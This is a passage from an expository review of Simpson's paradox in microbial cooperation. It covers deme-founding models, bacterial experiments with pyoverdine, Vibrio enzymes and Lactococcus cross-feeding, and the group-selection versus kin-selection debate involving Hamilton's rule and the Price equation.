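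### Starting from one mutant

As in the haystack model, the threshold does not explain how cooperation begins. In their 2015 paper, Melbinger and colleagues studied this question by placing one cooperator in a population of about 1,000, divided into 200 demes with about 5 founders each, and following its descendants through hundreds of cycles.

If the cycles are long, the mutant leaves descendants only if it has a deme to itself. The number of its companions follows the Poisson distribution, so the probability of this is e^(−B), or 13.5% for a mean of 2 founders, 5% for 3 and 0.7% for 5. The simulations with long cycles agreed closely with this probability. Even a mutant that survives the first cycle may not take over. With 5 founders, its pure deme would make up about 5% of the population at the first merging, which is far below the threshold, and by the formula its share would drop to about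 2% a cycle later.

With short cycles, the mutant cooperator can succeed even when it shares its deme with defectors. One cooperator among five founders raises the growth factor shared by the deme from 1 to 3. The cooperator reproduces at a rate of 2.7, slightly below the 3 of the defectors in its deme but well above the 1 of defectors in other demes. If the demes merge while this lead lasts, cooperators start the next cycle more numerous than before, without having to cross a threshold. The chance of survival therefore fell only slowly as the number of founders grew.

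Even so, chance determined whether most mutants' descendants survived. In two runs with identical settings and T = 4, where coexistence is stable, cooperators spread and persisted in one but were gone at the fifth merging in the other. A mutant's few descendants can be outcompeted within their deme or left out of the sample that founds the next demes. Nearly all extinctions happened in the first few cycles. In populations that reached coexistence, the share of cooperators rose early in each cycle, while the demes were growing, and fell as they filled up.

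Survival remained fairly likely even when the length of the cycles varied at random. Cooperators could also tolerate a reduction of up to about 20% in their rate of reproduction, and they still benefited when p was much smaller than 10.

Melbinger and colleagues call their assumptions a worst case for cooperators, because groups are founded entirely at random, with nothing to help cooperators find one another. That description is fair for the founding step, but complete merging helps cooperators, because they avoid the competition among relatives that comes with local dispersal.

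### Checking the model against the bacteria

In their 2012 paper, Cremer and colleagues compared their model with the five-round experiment of 2009. They estimated the growth rates from the published growth curves, which gave p = 6.6 and an advantage of 5% for non-producers. They started the simulation at 8.6% producers, with a mean of 2.5 or 3 founders per well, and adjusted nothing to fit the outcome. The simulated rise in the share of producers agreed well with the measured rise.

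Cremer and colleagues attribute the producers' success to group growth because the populations in the wells were still growing when the experimenters pooled them. The data cannot confirm this, because when they lengthened the simulated cycle from 12.5 hours to 375, group fixation replaced group growth and the producers took over in much the same way. With so few founders, either mechanism leads to a population of pure cooperators. According to the model, an experiment with 4 to 6 founders per well would distinguish the two mechanisms, because short cycles should end in coexistence and long ones in the producers' takeover or extinction, depending on their starting share.

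## 2012 to 2021: tests in other microbes

In the 2009 *E. coli* experiment, the team engineered the strains and made the groups by hand. In later studies, bacteria shared products that their species make in nature, though experimenters usually still divided them into wells or droplets. In 2012, Alexandra Penn and colleagues looked for Simpson's paradox in groups that bacteria had formed themselves and did not find it.

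Whether the effect occurs outside engineered systems also matters for medicine. Lissens, Joos and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation*, discuss drugs that stop bacteria from making shared products. A mutant that resists such a drug resumes production, and its sensitive neighbours benefit without the burden of production, so natural selection should remove the resistance. But Lissens and colleagues warn that the resistant mutants, as cooperators, could lose in local competition and still become more common in the population as a whole.

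### An iron-gathering molecule whose benefit levels off

The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* releases pyoverdine, a molecule that binds scarce iron and carries it into any cell that can take it up. In *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity*, Becker, Wienand and colleagues (2018) measured how much making pyoverdine burdens cells and how much having it helps them, then tested whether producers could increase their share of the whole population. Wild cells make less pyoverdine when iron is plentiful, which hides the burden, so the team built a strain that always makes it and paired it with one that never does.

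The producers grew 3–10% more slowly than the non-producers when both had enough iron. When iron was extremely scarce, non-producers could not grow alone. Adding pyoverdine raised their growth rate almost in proportion to its concentration up to about 1 micromolar, and adding more had no further effect. In mixed cultures both strains started growing at the same time, so producers had no privileged access to pyoverdine. The molecule lasted for at least 48 hours, and cells recycled it after use.

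For the main test, the team put about 10,000 cells into each of 96 wells and rolled dice to set each well's share of producers, which averaged a third. The share varied between wells about as much as if five random cells had founded each one (a variance of 0.042). During growth, the overall share of producers rose from 0.33 to about 0.5. It then dropped to about 0.2 before staying between 0.2 and 0.3 for at least 24 hours.

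Becker and colleagues' model shows why the gain was so brief. Let n be the fraction of its carrying capacity that a deme has reached, and v the pyoverdine concentration as a fraction of the level at which the benefit stops rising. While the deme is nearly empty and v is below 1, growth and production follow

dn/dt = nv and dv/dt = αnx

where x is the deme's share of producers and α measures how quickly pyoverdine builds up compared with growth. (These equations leave out the small cost of production.) Dividing the second equation by the first gives dv/dn = αx/v. If there is no pyoverdine at the start, when n = n₀, the benefit stops rising at

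n = n₀ + 1/(2αx)

The team's simulations used α = 200 and n₀ = 0.001. A deme with 75% producers then has all the pyoverdine it can use when it is only 0.4% full, and a deme with 25% producers when it is 1.1% full. After that, both grow at the same rate, and the first deme has nothing left but its head start. The table follows two such demes, with time in units in which a well-supplied, uncrowded culture grows 2.7-fold:

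| Time | Deme with 75% producers | Deme with 25% producers | Overall share of producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% full | 0.1% full | 0.50 |
| 8 | 21% full | 1% full | 0.72 |
| 12 | 93% full | 38% full | 0.61 |
| 16 | 100% full | 97% full | 0.50 |

With a production cost of 5%, the shares within the two demes would end at about 0.68 and 0.19, so the overall share would finish near 0.43 instead of returning to 0.50.

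The models of random growth from 2010 to 2015 had placed the peak at the end of exponential growth because they did not track the shared molecule as it accumulated. In the wells, the peak came about halfway through exponential growth. Wild bacteria save resources by making less pyoverdine once they have enough, but Becker and colleagues concluded that this would not prevent the long-term decline either, because every deme with any producers eventually reaches the same concentration.

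The team could not test whether repeated regrouping would preserve the gain, because wells with only a few founders would lose many of them to iron starvation before enough pyoverdine built up. Letting the founders grow with plentiful iron first might solve this, much as the founders in the 2009 experiment first multiplied without antibiotic.

Scarcity has a further disadvantage for producers, since making a shared molecule can reduce their fitness most when the molecule is most useful. In *Cost of cooperation rules selection for cheats in bacterial metapopulations*, Dumas and Kümmerli grew the related species *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in sets of separate patches. Non-producers of its siderophores (iron-binding molecules such as pyoverdine) spread readily when iron was scarce in every patch, because producers then had to make more siderophores and lost more fitness by doing so.

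### When full demes stay unequal

The gain can last if cooperative demes end up larger, rather than just filling up sooner. Bruger (2016), in *Quorum Sensing and the Stabilization of Cooperative Behavior in Vibrio Bacteria*, studied such a case in two marine and estuarine species, *Vibrio harveyi* and *Vibrio cholerae*. Both secrete enzymes that break down protein. Bruger grew them with the milk protein casein as their only food, so a population that made no enzymes had little to eat.

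*Vibrio* cells normally make the enzymes only when they are crowded. They detect crowding by quorum sensing, using signal molecules like the one in the 2009 experiment. For each species, Bruger compared this wild type with two mutants, an unconditional cooperator that always behaved as if crowded and a defector that never did. In well-mixed cultures of *V. harveyi*, defectors displaced the unconditional cooperators from any starting mixture. Defectors did no better than the wild type, which saves resources by not making the enzymes while cells are sparse, but the wild type could not invade a population of defectors either. The outcomes were the same in unshaken cultures.

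Bruger then started with about 90% defectors and spread the mixture over 96-well plates, with an average of one or two founders per well. The cells grew for three days (two for *V. cholerae*) before the next round of pooling and dilution. After seven cycles, both kinds of *V. harveyi* cooperator had almost completely replaced the defectors. In *V. cholerae*, the wild type rose from 10% to 80% and the unconditional cooperators to 95%.

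With so few founders per well, even rare cooperators had a good chance of avoiding defectors. If 10% of the cells are cooperators, the Poisson formula gives each cooperator a 41% chance of having no defector in its well when the mean is one founder, and 17% when it is two. In wells without cooperators, *V. harveyi* defectors were also still sparse after 72 hours on casein, so the experimenter did not have to pool the wells at a particular moment during growth. *V. cholerae* defectors grew considerably by 48 hours, which may be why cooperators of that species did not take over as fully.

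The unconditional cooperators of *V. harveyi* are the clearest example of Simpson's paradox in these experiments, because they lost to defectors whenever the two shared a culture. The wild type did not lose to defectors in shared cultures, so its rise is a weaker result. It shows only that separating the population into small demes helps a cooperator that can already compete with defectors.

The number of founders matters, not how severe the dilution looks. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) passed on either 1% or 15% of each population of *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that preys on other bacteria and forms spore-filled bodies when it starves. After ten cycles, bacteria from the 1% lines grew better and formed more spores than those from the 15% lines, but were worse at killing prey and at germinating. All four traits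 are cooperative, so a bottleneck can favour one kind of cooperation at the expense of another. But even the 1% bottleneck let through about 100,000 cells, far too many for chance to change the composition much, and the team never pooled the lines. The experiment therefore did not test Simpson's paradox.

Unequal yields also change the number of founders if each cycle dilutes the pooled population by a fixed factor. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* (Geyrhofer and Brenner, 2020) models such a cycle, with rocky shores as a natural example. At low tide, microbes grow in separate pools until the food runs out, and at high tide the sea mixes the pools, dilutes the cells and brings new food.

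In their simplest case, one strain grows more slowly but turns food into cells more efficiently. Suppose that its yield is 20% above the average of the two strains and its rival's is 20% below, and that an even mixture leaves two founders per pool after dilution. If X is the efficient strain's overall share, the mean number of founders is about

2 × [1 + 0.2(2X − 1)]

The average number of founders per pool is 1.6 when only the rival is present and 2.4 when only the efficient strain is. As the efficient strain spreads, the next pools therefore differ less from one another. If the efficient strain gained when the average was below two and lost when it was above two, this feedback would hold it at half of the population.

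Geyrhofer and Brenner found that either strain can take over under some settings, but that stable coexistence is likely. They found the same when cooperators shared resistance to an antibiotic or produced pyoverdine. In their model, pyoverdine increases the number of cells that a given amount of food can support, while in Becker and colleagues' *P. putida* model it increases only the speed of growth. Producer-rich demes therefore stay larger in Geyrhofer and Brenner's model but lose their size advantage in Becker and colleagues'. In the wells, the producers' overall share ended below its starting value, as the *P. putida* model implies.

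### Partners that must arrive together

A producer of pyoverdine or enzymes often does best when it founds a deme alone, but this doesn't help a cooperator that needs a partner of another type. In *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities* (2021), van Tatenhove-Pel, de Groot and colleagues studied this kind of dependence, called cross-feeding, in the dairy bacterium *Lactococcus lactis*.

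The experiment used three strains. Cooperator A lives on part of the milk sugar lactose and releases the rest as glucose. Cooperator B eats the glucose and breaks casein down into fragments that all three strains can use. The third strain, the cheater, consumes the sugars and fragments but provides no glucose or fragments for the others. In a medium with only lactose and casein, A and B need each other, and the cheater needs help from them.

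The team shook the culture with oil to make millions of water droplets, each with room for about 750 cells. Droplets had a mean of 0.15 founders, so most were empty, and nearly all of those with more than one founder had exactly two. After 20 hours the team broke the emulsion, pooled the cells and repeated the cycle. Over three cycles both cooperators increased and the cheater declined, as a model had predicted from measured growth alone. In an undivided suspension, the cheater outcompeted the cooperators.

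The result reversed when each strain could grow a little without the others, as happens among the microbes that make yoghurt and kefir. Suppose that a lone cooperator can fill 10% of a droplet and a lone cheater 20%, while a pair of A and B fills it completely. In a population of 25% A, 25% B and 50% cheaters, with 0.15 founders per droplet, a cooperator has a partner of the other type only about 4% of the time. Ignoring other combinations, its average number of descendants is roughly

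0.963 × 75 + 0.037 × 375 = 86

compared with about 150 for a cheater. Without the independent growth, the same cooperator would average about 14 descendants and a cheater fewer than one. A large advantage in a few droplets is enough to win when the other droplets produce nothing, but not when cheaters have a small advantage in nearly all of them.

More founders bring more partners together, but also expose more pairs to cheaters. For the same population, the Poisson distribution gives these chances:

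| Mean founders per droplet | Cooperator has a partner | Cheater has both A and B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4% | 0.1% | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 39% | 15% | 24 points |
| 10 | 92% | 84% | 7.5 points |

If a cooperator has probability p of sharing a droplet with its partner, a cheater has probability p² of sharing one with both kinds of cooperator, because it needs two separate encounters. The difference, p − p², is largest when p is one half, which corresponds to a mean of about 2.8 founders per droplet. In 4,000 simulations with different costs and benefits, van Tatenhove-Pel and colleagues found that cooperators did best with a mean of one or two. This number is lower partly because each founder gets a larger share of the droplet when there are fewer founders. In the laboratory, too, raising the number of founders to an intermediate level restored the cooperators' gain.

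The team describes this as a small window of opportunity for cooperation to evolve between cells that do not benefit from cooperating alone. Partners that stick together could escape this restriction because they would enter the same droplet even if there were few founders.

### Groups that bacteria form themselves

Penn and colleagues studied biofilms of *P. aeruginosa*, in which cells form small clusters called microcolonies and some later disperse. These clusters had seemed a natural counterpart to the demes in the models. The team tracked the proportions of wild-type cells, which make siderophores, and mutants that do not, within microcolonies.

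*Simpson's Paradox, Cooperation and Individuality in Bacterial Biofilms*, which Penn presented at the European Conference on Artificial Life in 2015, recounts the result and a possible explanation. Early on, the mutants grew less where they made up a larger share of the microcolony, as expected if they depended on producers. Later, the producers grew less where there were more of them. The later pattern works against Simpson's paradox, which requires the groups with the most producers to grow most.

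The mutants also occupied the interior of the microcolonies, so the two types were not evenly mixed. Cells within one microcolony may therefore have received very different amounts of siderophore. If so, the share of producers in a microcolony is a poor predictor of how much any one cell receives, and a group's composition is only weakly linked to its growth. For this reason, Penn suggested that a visible cluster may not be the group that shares the benefit.

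When sharing is unequal, producers may keep enough of the benefit to avoid being outcompeted locally, like the yeast cells that keep a little of their sugar. Their success is then not an example of Simpson's paradox. The *P. putida* experiment avoided this ambiguity because the cells in its well-mixed cultures shared pyoverdine evenly. In a biofilm, failure to find the paradox does not show whether cooperation is declining or some other process is maintaining it.

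Bruger thought that biofilms of other species, such as *Vibrio*, might give a different result, and tested a related situation without wells. Each colony started with about a million cells, half of them defectors, in soft agar that they could swim through. Defectors spread furthest when alone, but wild-type cooperators made up most of the cells at the edge of mixed colonies. Over the whole colony, wild-type *V. cholerae* increased its share and wild-type *V. harveyi* roughly kept its starting share, while unconditional cooperators of both species declined. *V. cholerae* mutants that could not swim also declined.

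The bacteria had themselves created some separation, which benefited cooperators that both grew and moved well. But the cooperators' share of the whole colony could increase through better growth at the edge, without any local loss to defectors. Identifying Simpson's paradox would also require measuring their share in many small areas.

### Measuring the effect without edges

Powers and colleagues proposed doing this by dividing the whole area into equal squares, which avoids having to decide where one group ends and the next begins. Averaging across the squares, with each counted equally, gives a local average to compare with the overall share.

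The sampling squares have to be placed independently of where the cells are. If one instead measured the share of cooperators around every individual in the three-deme example after growth, deme 1 would supply 450 of the 900 measurements because it has 450 members. The average would be 0.533, the same as the overall share, whereas counting each deme once gives 0.45. Sampling around individuals therefore hides the difference between the overall share and the average share per deme, even when it is large.

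To try the method, Powers and colleagues simulated 150 cooperators and 150 defectors scattered over a square 250 units wide. Offspring settled within 5 units of their parent, so clusters formed, but without fixed boundaries. Each cell benefited in line with the share of cooperators within a set radius. When the radius covered the whole area, the overall share of cooperators fell steadily, although the clusters were still visible. With a radius of 15 units, the overall share eventually rose while the local average fell. The overall share peaked after 14 generations and then declined. Mixing all the cells every 14 generations let cooperators keep gaining. When cells could move towards cooperators, the effect weakened because neighbourhoods became more alike.

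In the first few generations of the local simulation, the overall share of cooperators also fell, but more slowly than the local average. Powers and colleagues call even this a Simpson's paradox. It does not meet the stricter definition, which requires an overall rise, because differences between neighbourhoods were helping cooperators but not yet enough to increase their overall share.

If one square covers the whole area, the local and overall shares are identical. Powers and colleagues varied the size of the squares and found that the gap between the two shares was largest when the squares were about as wide as the distance over which cooperators helped others. A researcher could therefore photograph a biofilm, divide the images into squares of several sizes and use the size with the largest gap to estimate how far a shared molecule is effective. The researcher could also use the images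 to check whether squares or microcolonies match the sharing groups better, which Penn's result left uncertain.

Luján, Gómez and Buckling (2015), in *Siderophore cooperation of the bacterium Pseudomonas fluorescens in soil*, found that producers grew better than non-producers when each lived alone in compost. Non-producers could invade when rare but did not displace the producers, and Luján and colleagues inferred that the two types could coexist there. Non-producers did better when the team shook the soil with water, which suggests that the structure of soil protects cooperation. Researchers would need to compare local and overall shares to tell whether producers persist through Simpson's paradox or by keeping more of the benefit near themselves.

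## 1998 to 2026: group selection, kin selection or an effect of averaging

Biologists who agree on the numbers in the three-deme example can still disagree about what kind of selection it shows. Some say that selection between groups overcame selection within them. Others say that cooperators spread because they mostly helped relatives. One could also say that cooperators were simply the fitter type, since they left more descendants on average, and that nothing else needs explaining. In *Unto Others* (1998), David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober used Simpson's paradox to argue against this last view.

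### The averaging fallacy

Sober and Wilson introduce the paradox with university admissions, in a passage quoted in *a crash course in multilevel selection* (2012). Ninety women and 10 men apply to a department that accepts 30% of its applicants, while 10 women and 90 men apply to one that accepts 60%. Each department accepts women and men at the same rate, but 57 of the 100 men get in and only 33 of the 100 women, so anyone who saw only the totals would suspect a bias against women.

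Sober and Wilson thought that biologists made a similar mistake about groups, which they called the averaging fallacy. In the three-deme example, a cooperator does worse than a defector in every deme. The average cooperator still leaves 3.2 descendants and the average defector 2.8, but only because half of the cooperators live in the deme that grows fastest. The fallacy is to conclude from these averages that ordinary individual selection favoured cooperators, so that cooperating was never a sacrifice. This conclusion overlooks the difference between demes that gave cooperators the higher average.

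The averaging argument also rules out group selection by definition. Any type that spreads has left more descendants on average than its rival. If a higher average is enough to make a trait individually advantageous, no trait could spread by group selection.

The averages are correct and give the right overall share after one round of growth. They predict later rounds poorly because, as Discover's *selection on many levels* points out, counting across demes discards information about how the population is growing. If the demes never mix, the cooperators' share starts to fall in the third round, although one would expect it to keep rising from the averages of 3.2 and 2.8.

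Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, denied that Sober and Wilson's model is a case of Simpson's paradox. He also calculated its outcome without assigning fitness to groups or supposing that a force of group selection acts on them. His denial is hard to sustain, because altruists in the model lose share in each group and gain share overall, which is all the paradox requires. But the outcome can be calculated without group fitness, since counting every individual's descendants gives the same result as the Price equation. The arithmetic alone therefore cannot show that selection acts on groups.

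Wilson later made a related criticism of Hamilton's 1963 theory on ProSocial World. He argued that Hamilton had worked out what evolves in the total population without showing which type does better locally, and that group selection becomes visible only when one compares the two. Supporters of kin selection reply that the relatedness term in Hamilton's rule already includes the difference between demes.

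### Relatedness as a ratio of variances

Relatedness, in this statistical sense, measures how much likelier a cooperator is than a defector to have cooperators around it. In the three-deme example, half of the cooperators start in Deme 1, a third in Deme 2 and a sixth in Deme 3, so the average cooperator lives in a deme where the share of cooperators is

½ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.50 + ⅙ × 0.25 = 0.583

For the average defector the figure is 0.417. The difference, 0.167, is the relatedness r. Dividing the variance in deme shares by X(1 − X) gives the same number:

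**r = var(x_i) / [X(1 − X)]** = 0.0417 / 0.25 = 0.167

The average cooperator lives in a deme where the share of cooperators is mean(x_i²)/X. For the average defector, that share is mean(x_i(1 − x_i))/(1 − X). Subtracting the second from the first gives the ratio above, which is v in Wilson's 1975 condition.

Damore and Gore (2011) note in their review, *Understanding microbial cooperation*, that r is 1/M if M random cells found each deme. In the 2009 experiment with *E. coli*, r was about 0.5 when wells had a mean of 2.4 founders and about 0.005 when they had 200. The ten mixtures that the team prepared by hand had an r of 0.32. The experimenters created that figure by choosing the proportions, without any family structure, so "relatedness" can be far from its everyday meaning.

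Hamilton's rule now follows from the Price equation. Suppose that cooperating lowers an individual's growth factor by c, and that everyone in a deme, including the cooperators, gains b times the deme's share of cooperators. The two parts of the Price equation are then

- between demes: (b − c) × var(x_i)
- within demes: −c × [X(1 − X) − var(x_i)]

Their sum is b × var(x_i) − c × X(1 − X), and since var(x_i) equals r × X(1 − X),

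**mean(G_i) × ΔX = X(1 − X)(rb − c)**

Cooperators gain overall exactly when rb > c. The derivation groups the terms in the two parts of the Price equation by who loses fitness and who gains it, instead of by within and between demes, and adds no new process.

The three-deme example does not quite fit these assumptions, because the defectors' lead over cooperators varies from 1.2 in Deme 1 to 0.4 in Deme 3. The straight-line rule that best fits all 300 individuals has c = 0.72 and b = 6.72. With r = 0.167, rb is 1.12, which exceeds c by 0.40. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.25 and dividing by the mean growth factor of 3 gives 0.033, which is the rise in the cooperators' share from 0.50 to 0.533.

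The ratio counts each individual as one of its own neighbours, which matters in small demes. If n random adults interact, as in Hamilton's groups of 1975, the ratio is 1/n even though companions are unrelated. Weak altruists then spread if b/n > c. This condition can be read as kin selection, rb > c with r = 1/n, or as each altruist's own share of the benefit exceeding its cost, with r = 0. The ambiguity nearly vanishes when founders multiply before they interact, because a cell's neighbours then include many copies of itself.

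### The claim that it was kin selection all along

In 2006 Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a model in which cooperation spreads, as they saw it, by group selection and not by kin selection. Demes grow until they reach N members. A full deme that gains another member either splits in two, with probability q, in which case some other deme dies out, or loses one of its members at random. After each birth the offspring moves to another deme with probability λ. If splitting and migration are both rare and there are many demes, selection favours a cooperative mutant when

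b/c > 1 + N/D + λ/q

where D is the number of demes. With 100 demes of 10 members and no migration, the benefit must be more than 1.1 times the cost. If an offspring is as likely to migrate as a full deme is to split, it must be more than 2.1 times the cost.

Traulsen and Nowak suggested investigating whether the methods of kin selection could produce their result. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) derived the same inequality with those methods in *Group selection and kin selection*. Because splitting and migration are so rare, one type has time to take over each deme before either happens. Members of a deme then all descend from one recent ancestor, so relatedness in the competition between demes is 1.

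Lehmann and colleagues also built a more conventional model, in which all adults reproduce at once and then die, and every deme splits each generation. The condition had the same form, with the average number of migrants per deme in place of λ/q. In both models daughter groups compete with groups from the whole population, so relatives do not displace one another as they do in Taylor's viscous population. The researchers concluded that one can translate a group-selection model into a kin-selection model without changing the mathematics, and that claiming a separate mechanism only causes confusion.

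This translation shows that Traulsen and Nowak were wrong to call their mechanism distinct from kin selection. It also works in the opposite direction, so a biologist who prefers to track groups would still get the right answer.

*The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery of the role of relatedness* (Kay, Keller and Lehmann, 2020) examined how common such claims were. It reviewed the top 100 search results for each of "evolution of cooperation" and "evolution of altruism", 195 papers in total. Of these, 119 contained a formal model, and altruism evolved in 89 of those. Of these 89 papers, 43 attributed the result to something other than relatedness, such as "network reciprocity" or "spatial structure". In all 43, individuals reproduced and interacted locally, so those who helped one another were relatives.

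The vocabulary of these models often concealed the relatedness between neighbours. In one model, a player tries to enforce its strategy on a neighbour. Kay and colleagues explain that, in biological terms, an individual dies and the clonal offspring of a successful neighbour tends to replace it. Parents, offspring and siblings therefore end up next to each other, although the paper presenting the model mentions none of them.

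The survey is strong evidence that altruism needs relatedness, but Kay and colleagues judged the models by reading their life cycles, without calculating r, b and c for each one. They also counted a behaviour as altruism only if it lowered the actor's own lifetime fitness. In 28 of the other 30 models, cooperators benefited from their own behaviour. This definition excludes Hamilton's weak altruists, although they lose to defectors in every mixed group and can produce Simpson's paradox in groups of unrelated individuals.

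Association can also arise without common descent. A "green beard" gene gives its carriers a recognisable mark and makes them help others with the same mark. Damore and Gore describe a yeast gene that comes close, because it makes its carriers stick together in clumps, which protect the cells inside. Kay and colleagues doubt that green beards could sustain altruism independently of kinship, because a single gene must produce the mark, the recognition and the help, and models of the process are generally unstable.

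### Hamilton's rule measured in *E. coli*

The simple form of Hamilton's rule treats the benefit b and the cost c as fixed numbers. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler tested it on their engineered bacteria in *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system* (2010). They measured the growth of producers and non-producers in populations of different composition and used the measurements to estimate b, c and relatedness. The simple rule failed because the effects of the shared signal were not additive. An extra producer raised growth by different amounts in different cultures, so no single pair of values for b and c described all the populations.

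An invented example shows how much this matters. Non-producers grow by a factor of 1 in demes without producers, 5 in demes that are half producers, and would grow by a factor of 6 if nearly everyone else were a producer. Producers always grow by 1 less. Compare two populations, each made up of two demes of equal size:

| Producer shares in the two demes | r | b | c | rb − c | Overall share of producers |
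|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and ½ | ⅓ | 8 | 1 | +1.67 | 25% → 36% |
| ½ and 1 | ⅓ | 2 | 1 | −0.33 | 75% → 74% |

The two populations have the same relatedness and cost, but producers gain in the first and lose in the second. The first producers to join a deme help a great deal, while later ones add little. A researcher who measured the benefit, b, in the first population and applied it to the second would wrongly predict that producers gain there too.

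The rule works again in a generalised form, where b and c are the slopes of the straight line that best fits the population. The values of 6.72 and 0.72 for the three demes are slopes of this kind. They hold only for that population and have to be measured again when its composition changes. Damore and Gore warn that the procedure can become "a cumbersome way to add up fitnesses" rather than a means of prediction.

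They also explain why microbes rarely satisfy the simple rule. Growth compounds, so even if each additional producer raised the division rate by the same amount, the effect on final numbers would not be additive. One, two and three doublings give growth factors of 2, 4 and 8. The departure from additivity is negligible when payoffs barely affect growth, but not in an antibiotic or on a sugar that only producers can break down, where payoffs may determine whether a cell divides or dies.

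Damore and Gore favour a different generalisation by Jeff Smith and colleagues (2010), which fits curves instead of straight lines to the growth of each type. It adds terms for synergy between cooperators and for features of the types' distribution across groups other than the variance, so the costs and benefits no longer change with the population's structure. But the extra terms are harder to interpret, and the method does not cover the effects of density or time on growth, which matter in the bacterial experiments.

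Whether Hamilton's rule can fail therefore depends on how b and c are defined. Van Veelen shows in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) that the rule can fail if they are counterfactual effects, meaning what would change if an individual behaved differently, but not if they are regression slopes. The regression form, as *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out, applies to every case of natural selection, including those with no relatedness, so it cannot by itself explain what is special about any particular case.

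Hamilton's original rule does well when the costs and benefits of helping are additive, as it assumes. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested it in simulated robots that met this assumption. The rule accurately predicted when altruism evolved, even though mutations had large effects and genes interacted with one another. The comparison with *E. coli* suggests that non-additive benefits reduce the rule's accuracy more than complicated genetics does.

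### When does a difference between groups count as group selection?

Supporters of group selection face a similar difficulty with the Price equation. The equation correctly adds up the changes within and between demes, but the between-deme part need not come from any effect of the demes on their members.

Suppose that a species has fast breeders, which leave 3 offspring each, and slow breeders, which leave 1, and that individuals do not help or hinder one another. Three demes with fast-breeder shares of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 grow by factors of 2.5, 2 and 1.5. Growth and the share of fast breeders covary positively across demes, so the Price equation has a positive between-deme term, even though every individual would have had as many offspring in any other deme, or alone.

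Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth proposed an alternative in 1987, called contextual analysis. It regresses each individual's number of descendants on both the individual's own type and the composition of its group. Group selection is present if group composition still makes a difference to the number of descendants when the individual's type is held constant. Composition makes no difference for the fast and slow breeders, so by this test there is no group selection among them.

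Charles Goodnight, James Schwartz and Lori Stevens applied the method to several standard models in 1992 and found that it has the opposite problem. It detects group selection under soft selection, where every deme contributes equally. The table compares the two methods, with the number of descendants scaled so that the average individual leaves one:

| | Effect of own type | Effect of deme share | Between-deme part of the Price equation | Change in overall share |
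|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and slow breeders | +1 | 0 | +0.042 | +0.25 |
| Cooperators, hard selection | −0.24 | +2.24 | +0.083 | +0.033 |
| Cooperators, soft selection | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0 | −0.05 |

Under soft selection, Demes 1 and 3 of the three-deme example send out the same number of descendants. But a defector leaves 1.2 descendants in Deme 1 and only 1.07 in Deme 3, because Deme 1 has more cooperators, which compete less strongly for the deme's fixed number of places. An individual's success therefore depends on its group even though no group produces more descendants than another.

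The philosopher Samir Okasha compared the Price equation and contextual analysis at length in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). The Price equation detects whether groups' output varies with their composition, while contextual analysis detects whether a group's composition affects the success of its individual members. Which method seems right depends on what one means by "group selection". Many biologists would want both conditions to hold before speaking of group selection.

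Simpson's paradox passes both tests. If demes had no effect on their members, each type would leave the same number of descendants everywhere, and a type that lost in every mixed deme would also lose overall. If all demes contributed equally, the between-deme part would be zero and cooperators would lose. The paradox therefore cannot occur in the examples on which the methods disagree.

The regression for hard selection also gave b and c for Hamilton's rule. The effect of own type is −c and the effect of deme share is b, each divided by the mean growth factor of 3. Supporters of kin selection multiply b by relatedness, and supporters of contextual analysis call b the group effect, but both fit the same regression to the same data.

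Neither method can show that cooperation caused the unequal growth. If Deme 1 had contained more food, its extra growth would still have appeared in the regression as an effect of its cooperators. An experiment can separate the two explanations. Chuang and colleagues did this in 2009 by adding synthetic signal to their cultures.

### The sure-thing principle

The overall gain of cooperators also seems to break a rule of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. Someone who would prefer an option whether or not an event happens should prefer it without knowing whether the event will happen. Blyth's 1972 paper set Simpson's paradox against this principle. Defectors do better than cooperators in Demes 1, 2 and 3, so it seems that they must do better overall.

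This inference is safe only if the two types are spread over the demes in the same proportions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that no reversal can occur when the option, such as a treatment, is uncorrelated with the subgroups, and illustrates it with Simpson's medical figures. A treatment raises the recovery rate from 57% to 61% among men and from 40% to 44% among women, but overall half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover. This happens because men recover more often, and they make up 7 of the 12 untreated patients but only 13 of the 40 treated ones. If the treated group had the same proportion of men as the untreated group, about 54% of treated patients would recover, and the treatment's advantage would reappear.

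Cooperators and defectors likewise differ in where they start, so the defectors' advantage in every deme need not carry over to the whole population.

The principle does apply to a single individual whose deme is already fixed. A cooperator that switched to defecting would stay in its deme with its surroundings unchanged, so defecting is the better option for every individual in the example. The average cooperator still does better than the average defector, but that comparison is between individuals whose surroundings differ.

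One can also measure the change in the overall share by comparing the whole population before and after growth. The weights are then the deme sizes. The inference holds under soft selection, which keeps these sizes equal, but can fail under hard selection, which lets growth change them.

### Disagreements about words and about outcomes

Much of the dispute is about description. If both camps assume the same founding, growth and mixing, they calculate the same final share of cooperators, 0.533 in the three-deme example. They can still disagree about questions that no measurement of that population would settle: whether to call cooperators altruists, whether clones in a test tube are kin, and whether a group effect should be called group selection.

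The shorthand versions of the theories, however, lead to wrong predictions, each in different circumstances. "Cooperation spreads when neighbours are relatives" fails in Taylor's viscous population, because the relatives also compete with each other. "Cooperation spreads when cooperative groups do better" fails for strong altruism in Hamilton's random groups, and whenever local crowding cancels the groups' unequal growth before they mix.

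Relatedness can still be a useful rough guide in nature. *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota* (2021) compared species of human gut microbes and found that relatedness helped predict how many genes they carry for six forms of cooperation. This counts against the claim that kin selection theory is useless for microbes. The finding does not show whether a given population of producers will gain or lose in the next cycle, because that also depends on where they compete and how their benefits add up.

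Relatedness is also difficult to estimate. Researchers who cannot track the cooperative gene itself often use unrelated stretches of DNA as markers. Damore and Gore point out that this works only under weak selection. If non-producers rapidly take over mixed demes, the cooperative gene's distribution soon differs from that of the markers, and the estimate of r is wrong for the cooperative gene.

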